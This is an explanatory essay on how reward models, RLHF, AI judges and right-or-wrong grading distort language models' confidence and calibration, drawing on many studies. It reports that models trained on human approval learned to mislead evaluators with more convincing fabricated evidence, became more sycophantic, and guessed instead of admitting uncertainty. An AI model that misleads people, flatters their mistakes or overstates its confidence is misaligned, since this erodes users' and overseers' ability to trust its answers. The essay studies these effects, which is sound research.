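A reward model is trained to predict raters' choices, so it can learn their mistakes and still score well. Suppose raters compare a right answer with a wrong one 100 times. In 80 of the pairs, both answers sound equally confident and the raters choose the right one. In the other 20, only the right answer contains a hedge, and they choose the wrong one. A reward model that perfectly imitates the raters predicts all 100 choices but favors the right answer in only 80 pairs. A reward model that always favored the right answer would predict only 80 of the choices, so it would score worse on agreement with raters, the usual measure.

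In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave students with programming experience ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a given problem. The students often relied on a few simple tests. The researchers imitated this with a reward that checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated more strongly with the students' verdicts (0.59) than the program's actual correctness did (0.49). The correlation between different students' verdicts was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

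### How do reward models score confidence?

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested reward models with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. The researchers added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10, using random numbers from 7 to 10 as high confidence and from 0 to 3 as low. They compared scores under four conditions:

| Comparison | Result |
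|---|---|
| Chosen answer against rejected answer, no stated confidence | The chosen answer usually scored higher |
| Chosen answer with low confidence against rejected answer with high confidence | The rejected answer won far more often than before |
| Chosen answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence | High confidence scored higher |
| Rejected answer with high confidence against the same answer with low confidence | High confidence scored higher |

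Each of the last two comparisons pairs identical answers, so only the stated confidence can explain the difference. The third result isn't a fault in itself, because a right answer deserves high confidence. The fourth is more troubling, but a rejected answer isn't always false, since RewardBench also covers safety and general conversation, where an answer can be worse for many other reasons.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity in *One Bias After Another* by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. They tested five reward models on four question sets, including grade-school math and MMLU. Each answer began either with "The answer is" or with a hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". An accurate reward model should score the direct right answer highest, followed by the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer.

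The first two percentage columns below are averages over the four question sets, and ideally both would be 100%. The last column shows how much less often the right answer beat the wrong one after the researchers hedged the right answer.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer without a hedge | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer (percentage points) |
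|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

The average loss was 22.6 points. Skywork Llama 8B led the leaderboard of RewardBench2, a newer benchmark for reward models, picking the better answer 89% of the time. Yet in Fein and colleagues' test, it scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one in more than half of the comparisons. High accuracy on general preference benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will score hedged answers sensibly.

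The size of the penalty depends on the questions as well as the model. On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model gave the higher score to the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time, compared with between 6% and 28% on the other three question sets.

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, lost the least accuracy, but even without hedges it picked the right answer only about half the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* had tested the same model on questions about capital cities and found average scores of 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic wording and −1.86 for hedges. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain wording and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. In the datasets used to train the model, raters had chosen it in at most 55% of such pairs. The test answers were very short, so the hedge made up much of the text, which may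 have enlarged the gap.

However, some reward models favor confidence somewhat more on questions where they identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues also labeled answers with low, medium or high confidence, and measured how strongly a reward model's preference for higher labels correlated with whether it had identified the right answer. An ideal model would show a strong positive correlation. The correlation was weak for Skywork Llama 8B (0.35) and the AllenAI model (0.27), and zero for DeBERTa.

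It also seems that a reward model's penalty for hedging can be reduced with little effect on its other judgments. Fein and colleagues removed a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. Hedging the right answer then lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in every model, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at about 70%.

### Does the preference reach the trained model?

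Models express more confidence after preference training, but linking this to the raters is harder. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after RLHF, using prompts that asked them to say how certain they were. The models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases before RLHF, but used emphatic phrases more often than they hedged afterward.

Neither the raters nor the reward model favored emphasis over plain wording, but the prompts asked the models to say how certain they were, which discouraged plain answers. The reward model scored emphasis well above hedging. Without such a request, the nine post-trained models in the study used either kind of phrase in at most 5% of their answers. We would expect this if preference training had mainly taught them to avoid hedges.

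*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* compared two models immediately before and after preference training, so fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the changes in their confidence. One model was based on Llama 3 8B and trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The other was Tülu 2 7B, trained with DPO. Both rated their confidence from 0 to 10 on questions that require common sense. Their ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training, but nearly all were near the top afterward. In further experiments on six sets of questions, standard PPO generally improved accuracy but worsened both ECE and AUROC.

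The reward model's preference for high numbers can't have caused the whole change directly. In those further experiments, the prompts for standard PPO training didn't ask for a confidence, so the reward model would rarely have scored one. The language model may have learned from rewards for unhedged wording and carried the habit over to numbers, or PPO may have raised its confidence in some other way. Optimization can also amplify small differences in reward, so even a weak preference among raters could strongly affect the model's behavior.

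Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from models before and after RLHF. The training barely improved accuracy, but people accepted more of the models' wrong answers. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading a model's argument for one of them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. On a programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%.

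Even before RLHF, the evaluators of the passages gave the wrong verdict more than 40% of the time, and guessing between the two options would give a 50% error rate. After one of the training runs, they were wrong 58.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to more persuasive arguments, for example more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. They didn't measure the effect of confident wording separately.

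Wen and colleagues also reported that evaluators became more confident in their wrong verdicts, but these confidence ratings are hard to interpret. On the programming task, a verdict given with 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and an unsure evaluator got $2 either way. Someone guessing with even odds could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this payment scheme isn't a proper scoring rule.

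The effect of RLHF in this study is also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it, and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but the increases in accepted errors are weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people. The criticism has less bearing on the evaluators' high error rates before RLHF.

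### Do AI judges have the same preference?

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers, and these AI judges can favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) examined VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images rated by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Among answers of similar length, the preferred ones contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. In the mostly human-rated datasets, hedges were more common in the rejected answers.

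The difference may partly reflect how people and models describe pictures. The ratio was highest for "appears to" (1.85) and "suggests" (1.71), which often introduce an inference about a scene. It was lower for "could be" (1.20) and "might be" (1.15), which express doubt more directly, but the rarer "may be" had a ratio of 1.70. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones.

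Better answers didn't seem to contain more hedges in general. When Liang and colleagues ranked answers from VLFeedback using their own measure of how well each one matched the image, the preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges.

They then tested three newer judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. They took 96 answers from a small model and rewrote them without changing the claims about the image, for example by replacing "there is" with "there appears to be". All three judges scored the rewritten answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on averages of 2.1 to 2.4. But the rewriting also added a stock opening and a sentence of filler, so hedging may not have been the reason. The judges had also found invented details in more than half of the original answers. Hedging a false claim makes it less misleading, so part of the increase may have been deserved.

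DPO on the VLFeedback labels made LLaVA 1.5 7B use 2.3 times as many hedges in its answers about images. But DPO made Tülu 2 state higher confidence, so the method doesn't always push expressed confidence in the same direction. The labels probably matter a good deal, although hedges in image descriptions and numerical confidence are different signals.

AI judges may favor hedges while people don't, but comparing VLFeedback with the mostly human datasets can't establish this, because they differ in subject matter as well as raters. People might also favor "appears to be" in a description of a photograph. The simplest test would be to have people and AI judges rate the same pairs. Until that is done, we can't assume that results from human raters apply to models trained on AI ratings.

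## Can reward optimization distort confidence even when the reward is accurate?

Reward optimization can distort a model's confidence, at least as measured by its token probabilities, even when the reward scores every answer correctly. A model earns the most reward by giving its best answer every time, so training raises that answer's probability above its chance of being right. Training affects the confidence a model states in words less directly, because a reward for correct answers doesn't increase when the model states a higher number.

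### How training reweights the base model

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, since a model that chases reward alone may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_base(y)) over the answers y that the new model π writes, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the goal of training as maximizing

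E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base).

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the tilt strength β determines how much reward counts relative to the penalty. (Many papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is the inverse of this one.) The "base" is whatever model this stage of training starts from, which has often already had supervised fine-tuning. The best possible model is

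π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the goal for any model π can be rewritten as (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π, π_new)]. Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π_new.

Z cancels out when we compare two answers:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward gap).

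Suppose the base model words an answer confidently half the time and hedges it the other half, and the confident version scores 1 point higher. That is the gap a reward model learns if raters choose the confident version 73% of the time. At β = 1, the model words the answer confidently 73% of the time, just as often as raters prefer it. At β = 3, it does so 95% of the time. The starting rate matters too:

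| Confident wording in the base model | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% | 60% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The size of the change depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so a gap of 0.2 at β = 5 has the same effect as a gap of 1 at β = 1. A slight preference among raters can therefore change the wording a lot if the optimization is strong.

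The formula describes an idealized end point, because Shapira and colleagues assume exact optimization and a reward model fitted to unlimited data. Real training stops earlier, and a network can't adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others.

### Which behaviors become more common?

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about how this reweighting changes behavior. Let g(x, y) be any bounded, measurable property of an answer, which covers practically anything a researcher could score on a limited scale. For example, g could be 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording. Then

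E_new[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, exp(βr)) / Z.

The new average of g is E_base[g × exp(βr)] / Z, where Z is the base model's average of exp(βr). Subtracting E_base[g] leaves the covariance of g and exp(βr) under the base model, divided by Z. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when the base model's answers that show it have a higher exp(βr), on average, than those that don't.

For a yes-or-no property with base rate p, the change in the rate is

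p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among answers with the property and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the example with a 50% starting rate and β = 1, this gives 0.25 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.86 = 0.23, which is the rise from 50% to 73%.

Shapira and colleagues used the theorem to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. For each prompt, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more replies, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. They didn't test confident wording,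 but the theorem applies to it equally.

A behavior can also spread without earning any reward of its own. Suppose a model's right answers to a question tend to sound more confident than its wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the wording:

| Answer | Base model | After training, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 40% | 64.5% |
| Right, hedged | 20% | 32.3% |
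| Wrong, confident | 10% | 0.8% |
| Wrong, hedged | 30% | 2.4% |

The share of answers worded confidently rises from 50% to 65%. The increase is justified on this question because the model's accuracy has risen from 60% to 97%. The model would become overconfident if it also used the more confident wording on questions where its accuracy had not improved.

The average reward for a behavior doesn't always predict whether it will become more common. If β is small, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r), so the average predicts it well. As β grows, exp(βr) gives increasing weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose hedged answers always score 1, while confident answers score 0 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise. Confident answers average only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 their share falls from 50% to 45%. At β = 2 it rises to 85%, because the rare answers that score 3 receive most of the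 weight. Measurements of a reward model's average bias are therefore less informative about strongly optimized models.

### Concentration without a taste for confidence

The theorem concerns what a model writes. Reward optimization affects token probabilities more directly, because reweighting changes the numbers that researchers read as confidence. Without a penalty, a reward for correctness drives the probability of the best answer to 100%. A penalty keeps it below 100%, but still above the chance that the answer is right.

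Suppose a model can't tell apart a large set of questions, each with two possible answers. The answer it favors is right 70% of the time, and the base model gives that answer a probability of 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for the favored answer and 0.3 for the other, a gap of 0.4. At β = 5, training multiplies the 7-to-3 odds by exp(5 × 0.4) = exp(2), which raises the favored answer's probability to 94.5%.

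For a favored answer with any chance p, the new odds are p/(1 − p) × exp(β(2p − 1)):

| Chance that the favored answer is right | Token probability, β = 1 | Token probability, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 80% |
| 70% | 78% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.8% |

Unless answers are exactly tied, the model becomes overconfident in the one it favors. This concentration of probability harms calibration but not discrimination. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, and a lookup table could convert the new probabilities back into the old ones.

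The training also makes the model more useful. If the model samples its answers from its own probabilities, it is right 58% of the time before training (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 68% afterward.

### Raters who disagree

Disagreement among raters can also concentrate probability on one answer. Suppose a base model gives two answers the same probability, and 60% of raters prefer the first. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly learns a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Optimization changes the odds of the first answer to 1.5 to the power β. The model gives that answer 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, and 88% of the time at β = 5. If the two answers are equally likely to be right, these probabilities are 10 and 38 points too high.

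*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can lose minority opinions even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a 51% to 49% split among raters is enough to make the model always give the majority's answer. With the usual penalty, the model is guaranteed to match the raters' split only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the starting model gives all answers the same probability, which no real language model does.

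Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards the minority. In their analysis of the usual penalty, the main cause is a lopsided starting model. If the starting model gives an answer a 1% share and 60% of raters prefer that answer, training at β = 1 raises its share to only 1.5%, so the model disregards the majority instead. When they compared pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, the starting model usually gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. One possible reason is that every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a short answer can be far more probable than a long one. The rise from 60% to 88% comes from β alone, because the starting model in that example is even.

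Preserving the share of raters who prefer each answer is a different goal from calibration. If 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, a model that recommends tea 60% of the time represents them fairly, but calibration doesn't apply because there is no right answer. The two goals coincide only if the share of raters who prefer an answer equals its chance of being right.

Disagreement had the opposite effect on Ali's bettors, pulling the odds toward the middle. Each extra dollar bet on the favorite lowers its payout, until the other horse becomes more attractive. By contrast, a reward model gives an answer the same score however often the language model writes it, so only the penalty limits the answer's probability. With a strong enough penalty, reward training also pulls probabilities toward the middle. At β = 0.5, the split of 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45.

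### Why predicting text tends to produce calibration

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimize the logarithmic score, also called the cross-entropy loss, and a small calculation shows why this favors calibration. Suppose a model gives its favored answers a probability q on some set of questions, and they are right a fraction a of the time. Now multiply the odds of those answers by exp(τ), where τ is a small number. At τ = 0, the slope of the average loss is exactly

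q − a,

which is the gap between confidence and accuracy. With q = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so the model can reduce its loss by making τ slightly negative. No such improvement is possible once the gap is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a version of this argument for whole texts. They rescale the probability of every text above a certain threshold and show that the slope of the loss equals the miscalibration at that threshold.

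Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no easy adjustment would reduce its loss. Their proof and the formula for reward training use adjustments of the same form. A perfectly calibrated model therefore can't reduce its loss by tilting toward its favored answers, but it can increase its reward. In the 70% example, raising the favored answer's probability from 70% to 94.5% increases the average loss from 0.61 to 0.91 and the average reward from 0.58 to 0.68.

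Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 experiments with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. They again measured confidence as the share of answers that matched the most common one. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Larger or more accurate base models were not noticeably better calibrated.

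The theory requires a model to be able to predict its own answers in advance, which is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. That would explain why base models were poorly calibrated on math problems when they reasoned step by step. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this by training a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with three styles of answer on grade-school math. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

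Users don't always want a model that is calibrated as a predictor of text. A base model that has never seen someone's birthday may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates and write one of them. The probability of 1/365 is accurate, but the date is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Most users would prefer a model that says "I don't know", but training it to do so moves its probabilities away from those of the training text, which makes it less calibrated by their definition.

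### One model trained on the same data in three ways

Models trained by different methods usually differ in their training data too. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, removed this difference by training Qwen3 4B Instruct on the same examples in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same question relative to one another. The examples came from seven tasks, including news classification, trivia and grade-school math.

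For multiple-choice tasks, Xie and colleagues measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the allowed labels added up to 100%. For trivia and math, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes", much like P(True). These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
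| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Fine-tuning did far better on both ECE and AUROC. Xie and colleagues say that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence, but both lowered the ECE slightly, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That could account for most of the drop under GRPO, which raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and lowered the ECE by 2.8, but only about two thirds of the drop under DPO.

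The experiment shows that fine-tuning can repair a poorly calibrated model, while more reinforcement learning mostly leaves its calibration unchanged. It can't show what reinforcement learning does to a well-calibrated model, because the starting model had already been through GRPO at the end of its original training.

The examples also included questions about whether an answer was correct, with the correct verdict supplied. Fine-tuning on these questions applies a proper scoring rule to the same probability that Xie and colleagues later measured. GRPO instead gave 1 point for a right verdict and none for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, "Yes" earns 0.6 on average and "No" earns 0.4, so always saying "Yes" earns the most. The probability of "Yes" should therefore jump from near 0% to near 100% when the chance of being right passes 50%.

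The trivia results show such a jump. Xie and colleagues sorted each version's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows the average confidence in four of the middle groups, with the actual accuracy in brackets:

| Group | Starting model | Fine-tuning | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 98% (34%) | 31% (23%) | 0% (30%) | 0% (27%) |
| 5th | 100% (45%) | 46% (44%) | 1% (44%) | 29% (42%) |
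| 6th | 100% (59%) | 64% (64%) | 96% (67%) | 100% (62%) |
| 7th | 100% (74%) | 78% (81%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (88%) |

After GRPO, the model was nearly certain that answers with a 44% chance of being right were wrong, and nearly certain that answers with a 67% chance were right. The reward was accurate, and the model learned to give the verdict that earned the most reward. It was underconfident in answers with less than a 50% chance of being right and overconfident in those with more, so this training didn't simply make it more confident in its answers.

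The KL penalty can't have restrained GRPO much, because its coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000. The results come from one model, and none of the three methods used human preferences. For DPO, the rejected answer was a random wrong label or, for trivia and math, an empty response. The experiment therefore provides evidence about training objectives, but not about whether raters like confidence.

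### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

An accurate reward can also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know, because right-or-wrong grading scores "I don't know" the same as a mistake. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

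They propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and saying so in the question. The average score for an answer with chance p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Under the reweighting formula, the choice of grading rule could have a large effect. Suppose a base model says "I don't know" half the time on questions where its best guess has a 25% chance of being right. At β = 5, training with right-or-wrong grading cuts that share to 22%. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the same training raises it to 92%.

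*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer mistakes, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who selected models by accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

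Kalai and colleagues also gave the questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more when the penalty for mistakes was higher, but not enough. When the penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. With the 3-point penalty, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

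These scores measure a model's willingness to answer, which may differ from both its token probabilities and its stated confidence. The models may have overestimated their chances of being correct, or they may have judged them correctly and failed to apply the rule. The experiment didn't train any models under different grading, so it shows an incentive to guess and a tendency to guess too much, but not that the incentive caused the tendency.

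### Does concentration affect the confidence a model states?

A model can give an answer a high token probability and still state a lower confidence in it. For example, it could write "Lima" 95% of the time, always adding "I'm 70% sure." If Lima has a 70% chance of being right, the stated confidence is accurate but the token probability is 25 points too high.

Under the reweighting formula, a reward for correctness alone should not change how often a model states each confidence level for a given answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, exp(βr) is the same for "Lima, 70% sure" and "Lima, 90% sure". Training multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, so each percentage is as common as before among responses that say "Lima". The average stated confidence can still change because the mix of answers changes.

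Real training may not fully separate the answer from the confidence percentage, since the same weights produce both. The PPO results in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* can't be used to determine whether an accurate reward would distort confidence, because the reward model there favored confident answers.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested stated probabilities with a reward that was accurate and also proper. They trained Qwen3 4B to predict the results of gene experiments by stating a percentage from 1 to 99. The question was whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in a cell. The reward was the logarithmic score, so honesty was the best policy. They also ran a simulation with a very simple model and known probabilities. The data and the reward were the same for all the algorithms they compared:

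| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 0.002 | 0.036 |

Every reinforcement learning algorithm tested except standard GRPO produced well-calibrated probabilities. In the simulation, standard GRPO led the model to state 99% for every event whose true chance was above 50%, and 1% for every event whose true chance was below 50%.

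The distortion comes from how GRPO normalizes rewards. It takes several responses to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model writes two responses, one stating 70% and the other 80%. The 80% response scores 0.13 more than the other if the event happens and 0.41 less if it doesn't. On average, the 70% response scores about 0.03 higher.

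With only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. The response stating 80% is better in 70% of cases, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and the honest one averages −0.4. The same would happen with 80% and 99%, so stated confidence keeps moving toward the extreme. The reward still favors honesty, but the division removes the information about how much worse a confident mistake is than a cautious one.

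## Does the model keep a better estimate than the one it reports?

After post-training, a model often has better information about its chances of being right than its confidence shows. Researchers have obtained much better calibrated confidence from open chat models by rescaling their token probabilities or reading their internal activity. But some signals lose information. It is also hard to show that a model uses the information researchers find inside it, so these results don't establish that it has one true estimate and reports another.

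### Lost information and misreported information

Suppose a model answers three equally large groups of questions, with a different chance of being right in each. The table shows two ways in which training could distort its confidence:

| Chance of being right | Ordered report | Flat report |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |

Both reports have an ECE of about 0.25. The ordered report keeps the three groups in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.71, the same as for an honest report. A lookup table that changes 99% to 90%, 95% to 70% and 90% to 50% would repair it completely. The flat report has an AUROC of 0.5, and no table can repair it.

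*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a case of the first kind. The models it tested were systematically underconfident, but they ranked outcomes better than chance. A simple rescaling made them almost as well calibrated as training on a proper scoring rule did. Rescaling couldn't improve their discrimination because it doesn't change the ranking.

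A fall in AUROC means that a signal has lost information, but the model may still have that information elsewhere. A model that says "95%" every time could still assign token probabilities of 99%, 95% and 90% to different answers. AUROC could also fall because the distortion depends on the subject. If training added 20 points to the model's confidence on medical questions only, the ranking of answers within each subject would stay the same, but the AUROC over all questions would probably fall. A separate correction for medical questions would restore it.

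Another complication in comparing AUROC before and after training is that the answers change too. If a model stops making its most obvious mistakes, its remaining mistakes are harder to detect, so its AUROC can fall even if its self-assessment is as good as before.

ECE can improve even as a model's stated confidence becomes worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tested RLCR, a training method that rewards correct answers and scores the stated confidence with the Brier score. In all three model families, RLCR lowered the average ECE but also the AUROC, because the models moved toward stating nearly the same confidence every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise found that AUROC fell during standard training of this kind while ECE and the Brier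 score improved.

### How much can rescaling recover?

Some of the earliest evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who mainly studied models without post-training. They asked their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, whether its own answers were true. The probability it assigned to "true", called P(True), was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) much more than its AUROC. Even without the examples, P(True) separated many of the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and the examples mostly changed the probabilities assigned to them.

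"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports a quick experiment on a model after RLHF. The model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions looked badly miscalibrated, but changing the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. Temperature flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities by dividing the logarithm of each one by a number T, then converting the results back to probabilities that add up to 100%. With two options and T = 2.5, 99% becomes 86%, 90% becomes 71%, and 50% stays the same.

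Concentration, the effect of reward optimization on token probabilities, should respond well to this treatment. In the earlier two-answer example, a reward for correctness adds β(2p − 1) to the logarithm of the favored answer's odds. For p not too far from 50%, 2p − 1 is about half the logarithm of the original odds. Training therefore multiplies that logarithm by roughly 1 + β/2, and a temperature of 1 + β/2 roughly cancels the effect. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to β = 3:

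| Chance that the favored answer is right | Token probability after training, β = 3 | After rescaling, T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

The match is evidence against a large loss of information in that model's token probabilities, especially because one temperature worked on all three sets. Kadavath and colleagues warned, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't repair. The match also doesn't prove that concentration caused the miscalibration, since the same temperature would correct anything that stretches the probabilities in a similar way.

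Later chat models kept some of this information too. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 of them on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two versions of the prompt. Most were clearly overconfident. But in the ten most accurate models, the token probability of the chosen option predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 for SOLAR 10.7B to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. More accurate models tended to have a higher AUROC, but they weren't noticeably better calibrated.

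Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty but doesn't erase it. An AUROC of 0.60 shows that some information remains. But they didn't test the base models, whose AUROC could have been 0.60 or 0.80, so their data don't show whether fine-tuning removed any. AUROC did fall in some of the before-and-after comparisons of PPO and DPO described earlier.

### Information that survives in another signal

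Agreement among repeated answers can't measure a model's confidence if post-training makes the model give the same answer every time. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) collected ten answers to each of 790 questions about common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, a chat model gave essentially the same answer all ten times. Agreement is 100% on all of these questions, so it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities still had an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions.

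Post-training seems to cause much of this uniformity. On a subset of 200 questions, the base version of Qwen3 14B gave ten matching answers 1% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the chat version. The effect was much weaker in other models, at 4% for a version of Mistral 7B after DPO and 0.5% for Tülu 3. In this experiment, one signal failed where another retained some information, but an AUROC of 0.60 is only slightly better than guessing, and Liu reports about 0.52 for the same signal in another analysis of the full set.

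In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect by using base models to recalibrate their post-trained versions. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. Across five sets of questions and three model families, this lowered the average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16.

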